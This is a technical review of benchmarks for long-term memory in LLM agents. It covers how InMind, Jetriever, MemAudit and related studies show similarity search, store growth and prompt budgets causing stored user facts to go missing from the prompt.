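*Keep It InMind* introduces InMind, a benchmark of 125 tasks, and applies the three checks from the previous section to each task: a direct question, an inspection of the prompt and an in-context control.

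Most of the tasks come from public documents, such as food-allergy guidance, workplace safety rules, immigration rules and product recalls. The team sampled 3,380 passages across ten areas of life, in proportions that follow Anthropic's analysis of 37,657 conversations in which people sought personal guidance. An LLM read one passage at a time and judged whether it linked a personal fact to some later request. If so, the LLM wrote the user's statement of the fact, a direct question about it, an indirect request that depends on it, and an explanation of the link. It was told not to use any of the same content words in the statement and the indirect request. This produced 1,000 candidates, mostly written by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

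Besides helping to check facts, the documents supply associations that an LLM might not think of, such as a link in a drug label or a recall notice. If an LLM invents the associations in a test, it will tend to invent those that LLMs make easily.

Three filters then reduced the 1,000 candidates:

- BM25 and MiniLM, a small embedding model, scored each statement against its indirect request. The team discarded the 700 candidates with an obvious match.
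- An LLM removed facts that contradicted the background conversation, such as a cat owned by someone who had said they had no pets.
- Human experts checked that the link was correct, that it changed the answer and that the request gave no hint of the fact.

These left 113 tasks, and experts wrote another 12. None of the filters used the answers of any system under test.

Each task uses the same background history of 47 sessions, taken from LongMemEval. The user states the fact at the end of the ninth session, and 38 more sessions follow before the test. The system then receives the direct question and, separately, the indirect request. GPT-5-mini writes all the answers. In the in-context control, its prompt contains only the indirect request and the exchange in which the user states the fact.

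An LLM judge, also GPT-5-mini, measures target recall and application separately for the indirect request. For target recall, it checks whether the fact reached the prompt, without seeing the answer. For application, it checks that the fact was in the prompt and that the answer gave the expected warning or advice; both must be true.

### Results for six memory systems

The team tested six memory systems, each with two embedding models. MiniLM represents a text with 384 numbers, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large uses 3,072. They also tested a plain search that returns the top five raw exchanges. Each table cell gives the percentage with MiniLM first, then with the larger model.

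| System | Direct recall | Target recall | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-RAG | 97.6 / 93.6 | 5.6 / 11.2 | 4.8 / 7.2 |
| xMemory | 84.8 / 91.2 | 3.2 / 6.4 | 4.8 / 6.4 |
| Mem0 | 76.0 / 76.8 | 2.4 / 6.4 | 3.2 / 6.4 |
| A-Mem | 99.2 / 100.0 | 2.4 / 12.0 | 6.4 / 9.6 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 93.6 / 96.0 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 8.8 / 5.6 |
| MemoryOS | 87.2 / 96.8 | 2.4 / 7.2 | 8.0 / 14.4 |
| Plain embedding search | 92.0 / 97.6 | 0.8 / 6.4 | 9.6 / 16.0 |
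| Plain BM25 search | 53.6 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| Fact placed in the prompt | – | 100.0 | 84.0 |

With the fact in the prompt, GPT-5-mini applied it in 84.0% of tasks. None of the six memory systems exceeded 14.4%, and plain search reached 16.0% at best. The clearest example is A-Mem with the larger embedding model, which answered all 125 direct questions correctly but failed to deliver the fact to the prompt for 110 of the 125 indirect requests.

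The differences between systems are mostly noise. With 125 tasks, each rate at this level has a margin of error of 4 or 5 points, so the table doesn't show that plain search beats MemoryOS or that graphs are worse than lists.

### Warnings that didn't come from memory

Some numbers in the table look impossible. Application should never be higher than target recall, because it requires the fact to be in the prompt. Yet HippoRAG 2 with MiniLM delivered the fact in one task and was credited with applying it in eleven.

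The extra credit comes from answers that happen to include the right warning. For example, nothing in A-RAG's prompt for the macaron request mentioned the user's allergy, but its reply noted that macarons contain almonds and eggs and advised caution "if anyone has allergies". The judge can easily give credit for such a warning even though the stored fact played no part in it. A human expert reviewed 100 of the judge's application verdicts and disagreed with 15, all of which gave credit wrongly. The target-recall verdicts were more reliable, with 3 errors in 100.

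The published application rates are therefore too high. The expert found no case where the judge had wrongly withheld credit, so each system's true rate should be no higher than the lower of its two scores. That would make A-Mem's 9.6% the best result and reduce the 16.0% for plain search to 6.4% or less. The in-context control doesn't have this problem, because the fact is always in its prompt.

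A correct warning helps a user with an allergy whether or not it came from memory, so the team ran the judge again and asked only whether the answer contained the right advice. The systems scored between 18.4% and 29.6%, against 85.6% when the fact was placed directly in the prompt. HippoRAG 2 with MiniLM gave the right advice in 31 tasks, although it had put the fact in the prompt in only one. GPT-5-mini seems to give the right caution in about a fifth of these tasks without knowing anything about the user. The stored facts that the systems put in the prompt added very little to that, while placing the fact there directly added more than 50 points.

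### Weak models, lost facts, weak embeddings and short searches

A weak model is an unlikely explanation, because the model scored 84.0% in the in-context control (95% confidence interval 76.6% to 89.4%), compared with 16.0% using the best search (10.6% to 23.4%). But the control is easier than a real prompt. It contains one personal fact and one request, which strongly hints that the fact matters. The model might overlook the fact more often if the prompt held thirty other records. That could explain some of the difference between the two scores, but not the low target recall, which doesn't depend on the model's answer.

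A more capable LLM would also make little difference in most of these systems, because the host program searches with the user's own words.

*Keep It InMind* concludes from direct recall that the facts were written and survived 38 sessions, which is slightly more than it tested. For A-Mem, HippoRAG 2 and A-RAG, the team inserted the raw exchange into a store built in advance, so those systems never had to recognize the fact as worth keeping or preserve it through later updates. Mem0 and MemoryOS did process the later sessions, and Mem0 answered only about three-quarters of the direct questions correctly. Even if every wrong answer came from a lost fact, Mem0 with the larger embedding model still had the fact in its store for 76.8% of tasks but delivered it for 6.4%. For the other three systems, inserting the raw exchange helps this measurement because it guarantees that the fact was there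 to find.

Switching to a larger embedding model, which represents text with 3,072 numbers instead of 384, raised target recall for all six systems. A-Mem's rose from 2.4% to 12.0%. The team attributes this to larger embedding models absorbing some knowledge about the world from their training text. If many documents mention grapefruit alongside a certain drug, the embeddings of the two words move closer together. This effect is limited because many of the links in InMind are legal, religious or pharmacological, and the words they connect seldom appear together in text.

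A newer model than OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, released in 2024, might do better, though *Towards Root Memory* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the gain would be small. A separate team at the same university built its benchmark, IMLogic, which has 2,216 multiple-choice questions. Each question involves one memory that resembles the query but isn't enough for a good answer, and another that looks unrelated but is decisive. For example, a user who likes fish tanks also has a cat, which could harm fish in an open-top tank.

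When MiniLM retrieved the top 30 records, they included the similar memory for 82.7% of questions but the decisive one for only 26.9%. Receiving the similar memory alone also misled GPT-5.1. In 49% of those cases, it chose the answer that followed the apparent preference and overlooked the decisive fact.

Ding and colleagues then improved the search in several ways. The percentages below are correct answers from GPT-5.1, and random guessing would score 25%.

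| How GPT-5.1 received the memories | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| MiniLM embeddings | 34.0 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 40.0 |
| Reranking | 43.1 |
| Query rewriting and reranking | 43.4 |
| All memories, no search | 70.4 |

Better embeddings, reranking and query rewriting together recover less than 10 points of the 36-point gap between the weakest search and no search. IMLogic, much like InMind, uses questions designed to mislead similarity search, so the two benchmarks together are stronger evidence of why search ranks facts too low than of how often it does.

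The remaining possibility is that the systems didn't search thoroughly enough. A-RAG, the best test of this, gives GPT-5-mini a keyword search, an embedding search and a command for reading a record in full, and allows up to fifteen rounds. The system still applied the fact in only 4.8% and 7.2% of tasks.

More rounds of searching don't help much if every search starts from the request. Suppose a user with a cat asks about lilies for the table. The model could search for "what about this user could make lilies dangerous?", but the record of the cat resembles neither that question nor the original request. Searching for "does the user keep a cat?" would work, but the model must first recall that lilies are toxic to cats and think to check for one. It might also need to check for birds, toddlers and housemates with allergies. Each search is a guess about what the store contains, and there is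 no obvious limit to how many guesses the model might need.

This argument seems right for obscure links, but it is weaker for the macaron case. A-RAG's reply invited the user to mention "any allergies (macarons contain almond and egg)". The model had connected macarons with allergies by the time it wrote its answer, and the fact it requested was already in its store. A second search, for "allergies", would very likely have found the record, since A-RAG with MiniLM answered 97.6% of the direct questions, but the model had no reason to run one.

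InMind ran A-RAG with its default question-answering prompt. An instruction to look up allergies, diet, medication and household before giving advice might catch the more predictable cases. It would help less when a parent of three young children asks about a particular chest of drawers, because the needed link is a recall notice for that model. InMind therefore shows that A-RAG fails with this prompt and this LLM, not that repeated search can't work, and it describes generating guesses about which facts to look up as an open direction. A stronger LLM could matter for A-RAG in a way it doesn't for the other five systems, because A-RAG's LLM writes the searches.

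### What the rates can't tell a developer

The similarity filter has a large effect on the results. The team removed 700 of 1,000 candidates because the fact and the request matched too well, even though the instructions had already prohibited shared content words. As a rough illustration, if a search would have found all 700 of those facts and a tenth of the other 300, it would find 73% of the unfiltered set. This assumption is generous, but it shows that a target recall of 12% among the hardest cases is compatible with good performance overall. InMind's rates describe implicit associations, and no one has measured what share of ordinary requests involve one.

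The filter also affects the comparison between embedding models. MiniLM helped select the tasks and was then one of the two models tested, so its very low target recall is partly a result of the selection. The results for text-embedding-3-large, which the team didn't use to filter tasks, are the fairer measure. The team also checked the final tasks with a third embedding model that it hadn't used for filtering, and the needed memories were still no closer to the requests than unrelated ones were.

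Delivery rates vary more on a test of stated preferences in general. Chen and Paracha ran six memory systems on PrefEval, which tests whether an agent follows a preference the user expressed earlier in the conversation. The preference reached the prompt in 12% to 69% of cases, depending on the system. They counted a preference as present if at least 40% of its content words appeared in the prompt, so a loose paraphrase would count as missing. By this measure, even the best system missed almost a third of the preferences, although the conversations were much shorter than InMind's, with ten unrelated turns between the preference and the request.

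Another weakness is that GPT-5-mini both wrote and judged the answers. Models may favor their own writing, which would raise every score, including the control's. That bias therefore can't explain a difference of 68 points, but it could make the absolute figures inaccurate. The expert review gives some idea of the size of the error, and the team names the lack of an independent judge as the most significant gap in its method.

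InMind also doesn't penalize unnecessary warnings. An agent that ended every answer with a list of possible hazards would score well but be tiresome to use. Measuring this problem would require tasks where a stored fact looks relevant but should not change the answer, and InMind has none.

Not every task is as clear as the macaron one. In another, a user who has just accepted a job at Google asks whether Apple stock is a good investment. The expected answer points out a possible conflict of interest, but many sensible people would accept an answer that didn't. Cases like this are probably a minority, because the tasks lean toward health and safety, where a missed fact is easier to judge.

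### Scoring every record for usefulness

In a comment accompanying *Keep It InMind*, the team claims that agent memory "cannot be retrieve-only". Four months later, *Jetriever* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) described a retrieval-only system that does well on the same tasks. Three of *Jetriever*'s four authors also wrote *Keep It InMind*.

Jetriever gives up similarity search altogether. The reasoning is that an agent can't list every hazard that might connect a user to a request, but the store holds a limited number of records, and a program can check each of them. It works in three steps:

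1. For each stored exchange, it sends the exchange and the user's request to Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe. Jev returns a probability between 0 and 1 instead of text. The question is whether this exchange contains personal information that a correct, personalized response needs, including information that is only indirectly relevant.
2. It sorts all the exchanges by that probability.
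3. It puts the top five into the prompt of the LLM that answers.

This is close to making a model call for every record, which the retrieval hypothesis excluded. It is feasible because Jev produces only a single number, with no written reasoning.

For each InMind request, Jetriever ranked 241 exchanges, one of which contained the needed fact. Li and colleagues also ran BM25 and MiniLM on the same 241 exchanges. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the needed exchange ranked first, in the top five, and in the top ten. The last row shows the percentages expected from a random order.

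| Method | First | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetriever | 84.8 | 92.0 | 94.4 |
| BM25, user's words only | 1.6 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| MiniLM, user's words only | 0.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| BM25, whole exchange | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| MiniLM, whole exchange | 0.0 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Random order | 0.4 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

On these tasks, similarity search ranks records little better than random ordering does. Many decongestants are unsafe for people with high blood pressure, but when a user with that condition asks about cold medicine, MiniLM ranks the needed exchange 54th and BM25 ranks it 178th. Jetriever ranks it first. When a user with asthma asks about a family pet, BM25 ranks the needed exchange last, at 241st. Increasing k wouldn't fix a search like that, because the search would have to return most of the store.

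With Jetriever's top five exchanges in the prompt, GPT-5-mini applied the fact in 95 of the 125 tasks, or 76.0%. The fact was in the top five for 115 tasks, so the model applied no more than about 83% of the facts it received. That is close to the in-context control's 84.0%, which suggests that the four extra exchanges did little harm and that the control wasn't unrealistically easy.

The result narrows the conclusion of *Keep It InMind*. Jetriever is "retrieve-only", and it scored 76.0%, higher than the 68.8% that *Keep It InMind* reports for a profile the model could always see. The failure on implicit associations seems to come from using similarity to measure relevance, and a search with a better measure can find most of these facts.

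Jetriever does much worse when records are long. Li and colleagues repeated the test with whole sessions as records, which gave 47 candidates per request instead of 241. The needed session came first in only 49.6% of tasks and in the top five in 82.4%. One sentence about an allergy is a small part of a long session, so the other topics obscure it in the session's score. The needed session was in the top ten in 96.8% of tasks, but ten sessions is about a fifth of the user's history.

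Li and colleagues also compared Jev with two other kinds of scorer on 20 of the tasks. Laya, a small classifier with 421 million parameters, ranked the needed exchange in the top 50 for 6 tasks. The general-purpose LLM Qwen3.5-9B and Jev each did so for 18, but Jev ranked it first for 17 tasks and Qwen for 8. Li and colleagues conclude that a scorer needs broad knowledge to notice the link, and calibrated probabilities to rank the decisive record above only loosely relevant ones.

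The point about knowledge fits the data, but the point about calibration is less convincing. A scorer is calibrated if, among the records it scores at 0.8, about 80% turn out to be useful. A developer could rescale Qwen's scores to meet that standard without changing their order, so the ranking would be just as poor. Jev is evidently better at telling decisive records from plausible ones, but the experiment doesn't show whether that comes from its training for calibration, its size or something else. The difference is also only nine cases, from 20 tasks.

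Li and colleagues found no sign that tuning a scorer to hidden links makes it worse on ordinary questions. They compared Jetriever with ReFind, an agent that searches raw chat logs, on a random sample of 60 questions from MemoryAgentBench, a broader benchmark. Jetriever averaged 55.4% and ReFind 44.3%. Jetriever scored higher on 13 questions, lower on 3 and the same on 44. The 11-point lead is uncertain because the average gives equal weight to four categories, one of which had just three questions in the sample.

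Jetriever's InMind results come from a preprint by researchers testing on their own benchmark, with the same judge and again with no penalty for over-warning. Jetriever's question also mentions indirectly relevant information, which suits InMind closely. Jev is proprietary, so other researchers can't inspect it, and they may be unable to repeat the results if TypeSafe changes or withdraws it. The same three steps would work with any scorer, but the only open models in the comparison were much worse at ranking the right record first.

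Scoring all 241 exchanges cost an average of $0.00834 per request, or about $0.000035 per exchange, not counting the answer itself. Cost and time both grow in direct proportion to the number of stored exchanges. A request would cost about $0.35 with 10,000 stored exchanges and about $3.50 with 100,000. In a batch test with 100 simultaneous calls, Jev scored about 71 exchanges per second, and at that speed 100,000 exchanges would take more than twenty minutes. Narrowing the store to a shortlist with BM25 or embeddings first, the usual remedy, would discard the record about asthma before Jev could score it.

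## Facts that become harder to reach as the store grows

As a store grows, a search can start to miss a fact even though the fact, the request and the retriever haven't changed. Top-k search selects records by rank, and new records can outrank the fact while its cosine score stays the same.

In the deployment example, the key record scored 0.65 and ranked third of four. If k is 5, the search returns all four records, so the key record is always included. Now suppose the agent stores six more notes over the next few weeks, with embeddings in the same three invented dimensions.

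| New records | Embedding | Cosine with "Push the new release to production" |
|---|---|---|
| Three notes giving the days of later production releases | (5, 0, 1) each | 0.95 each |
| "Tell support before each release." | (3, 0, 1) | 0.92 |
| "The release checklist is in the team folder." | (3, 0, 2) | 0.81 |
| "Releases pause during the holidays." | (2, 0, 2) | 0.69 |

All six outrank the key record, which still scores 0.65 but now ranks ninth. The search returns five notes about releases and no key.

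How quickly this happens depends on how well the fact matches the request. Suppose a fact starts in third place and each added record independently has a 1% chance of outranking it. With k = 5, the fact stays in the results as long as no more than two of the n added records do so:

P(still in top 5) = Σ (i = 0 to 2) C(n, i) × 0.01^i × 0.99^(n−i)

Under these assumptions, the fact has a 92% chance of staying in the results after 100 records are added and a 24% chance after 400. If only one record in 10,000 would outrank the fact, as might be true for a direct question, it almost certainly stays in the results at either size. Direct questions can therefore keep finding the fact after indirect requests have stopped finding it.

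Increasing k, the number of records retrieved, helps up to a point. In tests of the memory system *Memanto* (2026), raising k from 10 to 100 added 28.4 points on LongMemEval, while better prompts added only 2.2. Presumably many of the needed records had ranked between 11 and 100. But k can't keep growing with the store, because prompt length is limited and extra records can distract the model. In *H2HMem* (2026), a benchmark of conversations between people, A-Mem did best at k = 15 and slightly worse beyond that.

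### Near-duplicates

The calculation above treats added records as independent, but real records often arrive in clusters, like the notes about release days. *MemX* (Sun, 2026) describes a memory system for assistants that run on the user's own computer. One of its test stores had 1,014 records, many based on the same templates. Without a step to remove duplicates, the top five results for questions about procedures were all variants of a single topic.

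MemX removes exact copies and then returns at most one record for each combination of type and tags. The second rule can exclude a record the agent needs. If the deployment key record had the same type and tags as a higher-scoring note about releases, MemX would leave out the key record for that request.

Agents also clutter their own stores. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) studies how copies from one source build up when an agent repeatedly retrieves a memory and writes it back. In *MINTEval* (2026), the memory system Mem-α rarely used its delete operation on any dataset, so outdated and conflicting records accumulate.

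Some scoring formulas make the problem worse over time. The Generative Agents and MemX scores both include recency, which in MemX halves for every 30 days since the system last retrieved the record. Once newer records push a fact below the cut-off, the system stops retrieving it, so its own score falls too.

Deleting useless records would slow the store's growth, but an agent's log of past retrievals may not show which ones are useless. Behnam (2026) proves this in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* for agents that always retrieve the same number of records. In the simplest version, the expected success of a task is a baseline plus the values of the k retrieved records. Adding 0.1 to every record's value and subtracting 0.1k from the baseline leaves every prediction unchanged. The log can therefore show that one record is worth more than another, but not whether either one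 helps. More data doesn't fix this unless k varies. The log also has no evidence about records that the search never returns, so it can't distinguish a critical fact that always ranks just below the top k from a worthless one.

### Adding up to 400 irrelevant sessions

Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, measured the effect of growth directly. For each LongMemEval question, they kept the sessions that contain the evidence, 1.2 on average, and added 0, 100, 200, 300 or 400 sessions not labelled as evidence for that question in LongMemEval. The history grew from about 4,200 tokens to 1.03 million, while the evidence, the correct answer and the number of records each search returned stayed the same. The agents ran on three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025 that is well behind the current best.

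Their main measure, Pass@B, is the share of runs that end in a correct answer after at most B calls to memory:

Pass@B = P(answer correct and memory calls ≤ B)

The main results use B = 2. Every run that failed either gave a wrong answer within the limit or went over the limit, regardless of its answer. The paper also reports the breakdown onset, the number of added sessions at which Pass@B first falls below a chosen threshold, here 70%.

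All figures in the table are percentages of runs. For OpenClaw and Mem0, Pass@2 is what remains after subtracting the two kinds of failure.

| Memory system | Qwen3 model | Pass@2, none added | Pass@2, 400 added | Wrong within limit, 400 added | Over limit, 400 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | 8B | 78.2 | 58.2 | 41.8 | 0.0 |
| HippoRAG | 32B | 82.6 | 63.5 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
| HippoRAG | 235B | 84.8 | 68.8 | 31.2 | 0.0 |
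| LiCoMemory | 8B | 53.5 | 52.2 | 9.2 | 38.6 |
| LiCoMemory | 32B | 78.6 | 78.5 | 5.8 | 15.7 |
| LiCoMemory | 235B | 81.4 | 80.1 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| OpenClaw | 8B | 58.0 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| OpenClaw | 32B | 63.5 | 58.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenClaw | 235B | 74.0 | 69.5 | 27.5 | 3.0 |
| Mem0 | 8B | 43.6 | 13.0 | 85.6 | 1.4 |
| Mem0 | 32B | 37.6 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 83.6 |
| Mem0 | 235B | 23.2 | 16.8 | 4.0 | 79.2 |

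HippoRAG, the predecessor of HippoRAG 2, lost 16 to 20 points. Its breakdown onset was 100 added sessions with the two smaller models and 300 with the largest. With the 32B model, it must have lost at least 12.6 of its 19.1 points over the first 100 added sessions. Before any were added, the store held about one session, and a search that returns twelve passages probably covered much of it. The "none added" column is therefore closer to an in-context control than to a test of search.

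LiCoMemory also stores memories in a graph but lets the agent search it several times. With the 32B and 235B models, it lost at most 1.3 points and stayed near 80%. With the 8B model, it was below 70% before any sessions were added.

Neither HippoRAG nor LiCoMemory is better for every model. With 400 added sessions, HippoRAG scores 6 points higher than LiCoMemory on the 8B model and 15 points lower on the 32B model. Claims about how well a memory system works with a large store therefore need to specify the model.

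Accuracy results also have to specify the limit on memory calls. If calls beyond the second don't count against an agent, LiCoMemory with the 8B model gets 63.1% of answers right at the largest store size, more than HippoRAG's 58.2%. Shao and colleagues applied the two-call limit after the runs had finished, so agents could continue past their second call. A separate cap on the agent's total steps also affected the results. In the first LiCoMemory runs, it kept the 8B model from ever making more than two memory calls. Shao and colleagues then loosened the cap and reran every case that had used exactly two calls. Across all store sizes, the share of runs over the limit rose from zero to 37.7%, and Pass@2 fell from 61.5% to 52.8%.

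The losses were smaller on LoCoMo, where HippoRAG and LiCoMemory lost 0.7 to 3.2 points with the same numbers of added sessions. The margins of error there are mostly around 6 points, so there may have been no loss. On LongMemEval, the margins are about 2 points, based on 2,000 queries per setting. But LongMemEval has only 500 questions, so if some queries are repeats, the true margins are wider, though probably not wide enough to explain a 16-point drop.

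### Wrong answers and long searches

OpenClaw, an agent that keeps its memory in text documents, usually searches once and answers. Almost all its failures are wrong answers given within the limit, and most of them have little to do with the store's growth. With nothing added to the store, the 8B model already answered wrongly in 42.0% of runs, compared with 54.5% at the largest store size. For the larger models, the rate rose by about 6 points, which could be due to chance with 200 questions per setting.

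Mem0 lets the agent search repeatedly. With a large store, the 8B model mostly stops early with a wrong answer. The two larger models keep searching and checking until they pass the limit, in 83.6% and 79.2% of runs. Store size explains only part of these overruns, since both models also passed the limit in 46.0% of runs when the store held only the evidence.

Going over the call limit takes more time and money, but the agent may still find the fact. Shao and colleagues tested this on MemOS-Tree, which stores memories in a tree. Allowing six calls instead of two raised the 235B model's score at the largest store size from 26.6% to 37.8%, but did not help the 32B model, which stayed at 2.4%.

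A wrong answer within the limit could be either a delivery failure or a use failure. The LLM judge saw only the question, the expected answer and the agent's answer, and Shao and colleagues didn't check whether the evidence had reached the prompt. Delivery failures are the more likely cause of the growing losses, because the number of records grew while the number of places for them stayed the same. But the records that filled those places may also have been more confusing to the model.

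### What the store holds and what a search returns

MemAudit, a June 2026 benchmark also known as MemProbe, measures separately how well an assistant stores facts and how well it retrieves them. The assistant helps each of 50 simulated users with 31 everyday tasks. Each user has 31 hidden characteristics, such as skills, past events and preferred kinds of help, which can come out during the conversations. GPT-5.4-mini then tries to infer each characteristic from the assistant's memory, first with the whole store and then with only the top five search results. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 1.

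The last two columns count the characteristics, out of 1,550, that scored at least 0.75.

| Memory system | Records per user | Score, whole store | Score, top 5 | Recovered, whole store | Recovered, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 109 | 0.611 | 0.540 | 950 | 769 |
| Word-for-word turns | 155 | 0.624 | 0.503 | 982 | 682 |
| Mem0 | 204 | 0.613 | 0.473 | 961 | 628 |
| Mem-T | 471 | 0.130 | 0.465 | 197 | 624 |

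Limiting GPT-5.4-mini to normal search results, instead of letting it read the whole store, reduced the number of characteristics it recovered by 19% for A-Mem, 31% for word-for-word turns and 35% for Mem0. The stores contained the information needed to work out these characteristics, but the search didn't return enough of it. Word-for-word turns gave the best results when the model read the whole store, but A-Mem's notes did when it relied on search. The whole-store result for Mem-T, which uses a model trained to manage memory, isn't meaningful because most of its stores were too long for GPT-5.4-mini to read.

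Scores fell more for single events than for general preferences. With Mem0, the score for past events fell from 0.423 to 0.242, while the score for preferred kinds of help fell only from 0.765 to 0.736. Users state in many conversations how they want to be helped, but they often mention an event just once. A drug allergy mentioned in passing is probably more like an event in this respect.

The loss is larger for systems with more records, which is consistent with crowding, but three systems can't establish a trend. Five Mem0 records also contain only about 1,000 characters, compared with about 3,400 for five word-for-word turns, so retrieving the same number of records gives the model much less text. MemAudit tests each store at only one size, so it doesn't show how the loss changes as a store grows.

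Its searches are also direct questions about what best describes the user's skill or preference, so the top-five score is closer to direct recall than to target recall. Indirect requests would probably miss more facts. The users' own tasks didn't need memory, since an assistant without it completed 99.9% of them, so none of the missing facts caused an availability failure during the test. A developer who looked only at completed tasks would see no difference between these stores.

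### Testing on a small store

*What Should an Agent Remember?* explains why a quick test that stores a few facts and checks that a new agent uses them can't detect a ranking problem. With k = 3 and no more than three records in the store, the search returns every record, however it ranks them.

Tests with a thousand records can also overstate how well retrieval works in larger stores. MemX put a correct record in the top five for 95.7% of questions on its store of 1,014 records, but for 51.6% on LongMemEval, with up to 220,349 records. The two tests also differ in language and in the kinds of questions, so size isn't the only possible cause. More records don't always make retrieval worse. Sun found that splitting LongMemEval's sessions into single facts, which creates far more records, roughly doubled the hit rate compared with storing whole sessions.

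Behnam offers a cleaner comparison, using the same questions and embeddings with different stores. Each LongMemEval question first had its own store, containing only the sessions with its evidence. Then all the questions shared one pooled store, and accuracy fell by 15.7 to 21.0 points for three Gemini models. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the highest score with separate stores, also had the largest drop, from 49.7% to 28.7%.

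Pooling probably makes facts harder to find than the growth of one user's history would, because it mixes conversations from different simulated users, so a question about "my dog" could match several dogs. The drop is still large enough that a developer who wants to know how an agent will behave after a year of use should test it with a store of the size expected by then and with the model the agent will use.

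## How the prompt is assembled and what is left out

Even when a search returns the right record, the model may not receive it. The host program limits the prompt's length and decides what to cut if the material doesn't fit. Suppose the program in the deployment example allows 4,000 tokens per call. It adds 1,500 tokens of instructions and then 1,800 tokens of recent messages, which leaves 700 for memory. If each record takes 150 tokens, only four fit. A key record in fifth place would appear in the log as a search result but would be missing from the prompt. If the program had added the five records before the recent messages, it would have had to cut only 50 tokens of conversation.

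Applications often limit prompts to far less text than the model can accept. *BUDGETBENCH* (Rao and Jaggi, 2026) calls this limit the active budget, as distinct from the context window. On a laptop, for example, a long prompt can take too much time and memory even if the model supports it. Each way of staying within the budget has a weakness. Truncation, which usually cuts the oldest text, takes little compute but discards early evidence. Summaries need extra LLM calls and drift from the original. Retrieval can work in very little space but fails when the request is too vague to search with. In pilot tests with small models, Rao and Jaggi could not establish whether a shortened prompt works as well as the full history.

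### Fifteen words or ninety

In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) measured the effect of a tight word limit on the prompt when the search had already found the relevant statements. The test questions concern facts that change, such as where someone lives. Each comes with 9 to 11 stored statements, some relevant and the rest distractors. For 102 of these questions, the program received correct labels showing which statements were still true. It removed the outdated ones and filled the prompt with the others up to the word limit. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, then answered the questions.

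| Word limit | Average words used | Current fact in the prompt (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14.7 | 15.7 | 13.7 |
| 20 | 20.3 | 30.4 | 25.5 |
| 30 | 30.2 | 40.2 | 33.3 |
| 40 | 40.2 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| 60 | 57.1 | 82.4 | 74.5 |
| 90 | 59.0 | 83.3 | 80.4 |
| 150 | 59.0 | 83.3 | 80.4 |

Accuracy closely follows how often the current fact reached the prompt, so most of the loss at low limits comes from leaving that fact out. The limits are tiny compared with those of a real agent, but the proportion of the filtered statements that fits may carry over. The filtered statements averaged 59 words, so a 15-word limit had room for about a quarter of them.

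GPT-4o-mini scored 59.8% when it received all the statements with no limit or filter. A program with exact information about which facts were current did worse than this under a 40-word limit.

### Recency rules

When space in the prompt is limited, a common approach is to keep the newest text. This helps the agent follow the conversation, because the latest messages usually show what "it" or "that file" refers to. But it works badly for lasting facts, such as an allergy, that are still relevant after fifty messages about something else.

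The novel-writing agent in *Epistemic Memory Failures in Long-Form Narrative Agents* produced more than 180,000 tokens in three months. Its program chose earlier material for the prompt by recency, which systematically left out key facts from the middle of chapters. As a result, characters later asked about things they had already learned.

The remedy was to extract important facts from the agent's record of events and add them to the prompt, marked as things the character already knew. This reduced the failure by 73% in relative terms, so a problem that occurred in 10% of scenes would then occur in 2.7%. The added text both supplied the facts and told the model how to treat them, and either could account for part of the improvement.

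### Filters for outdated records

If the store holds both an outdated record and its replacement, deleting the outdated one makes the agent's task easier. Vinayaka compared pasting in every record without labels, keeping every record but labeling the current ones, and deleting the outdated ones. With correct labels, deletion raised accuracy across all 530 questions from 60.0% to 77.5% for GPT-4o-mini, from 55.8% to 76.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 58.3% to 81.7% for a larger Claude Sonnet model. Adding headings and bullet points without deleting anything made no measurable difference for the two smaller models.

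Real filters make mistakes, so Vinayaka replaced a growing share of the correct labels with random wrong ones. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on 204 questions. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with pasting in everything without labels, which scored 62.3%.

| Labels correct (%) | Current facts deleted by the filter (%) | Label but keep everything | Delete "outdated" records |
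|---|---|---|---|
| 100.0 | 0.0 | +15.7 | +18.1 |
| 89.4 | 5.4 | +9.3 | +10.8 |
| 83.2 | 9.3 | +5.4 | +7.4 |
| 73.7 | 16.7 | −2.0 | +1.5 |
| 61.2 | 25.5 | −11.8 | −9.8 |
| 54.7 | 27.9 | −11.8 | −12.3 |

Wrongly deleting a current fact does more harm than wrongly keeping an outdated one. If the filter keeps key A by mistake, the model receives both keys and may still choose the right one, but if it deletes key B, the model can't choose it. Vinayaka tested each mistake separately with Haiku on 150 questions. At an error rate of 20%, a filter that wrongly kept outdated facts scored 18.0 points higher than no filter, while one that wrongly deleted current facts scored 4.7 points higher. At 40%, the first gained 10.7 points and the second lost 3.3, although that loss is within the margin of error.

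Labeling facts instead of deleting them keeps every current fact in the prompt, but at the highest error rates accuracy still fell by 11.8 points because the labels steered the model away from correct facts. Marking key B "superseded" instead of deleting it can therefore cause a use failure rather than a delivery failure, even though the mistake happened before the model saw the prompt.

Overall label accuracy is a poor predictor of whether a filter helps. A simple rule that put statements in date order labeled 81.2% of them correctly, but deleting records based on its labels did not improve GPT-4o-mini's score. When labels had random errors at a similar rate, filtering still raised the score by about 7 points. The rule's errors were concentrated where they did the most harm. It treated repeated statements as duplicates, so if a deployment key changed from A to B and back to A, it would discard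 the last change and treat B as current.

A filter can also delete facts that don't conflict. On two-step questions from MemoryAgentBench, an LLM often grouped facts about different subjects together, and the filter kept only the newest fact in each group. Accuracy fell from 9% without the filter to 4% with it. After Vinayaka changed the grouping step to handle one part of the question at a time, the filter raised accuracy from 14% to 28%. However, Vinayaka had adjusted the prompts on the same questions, and in a later run on 100 new questions, the gain was 3 points, which could be due to chance.

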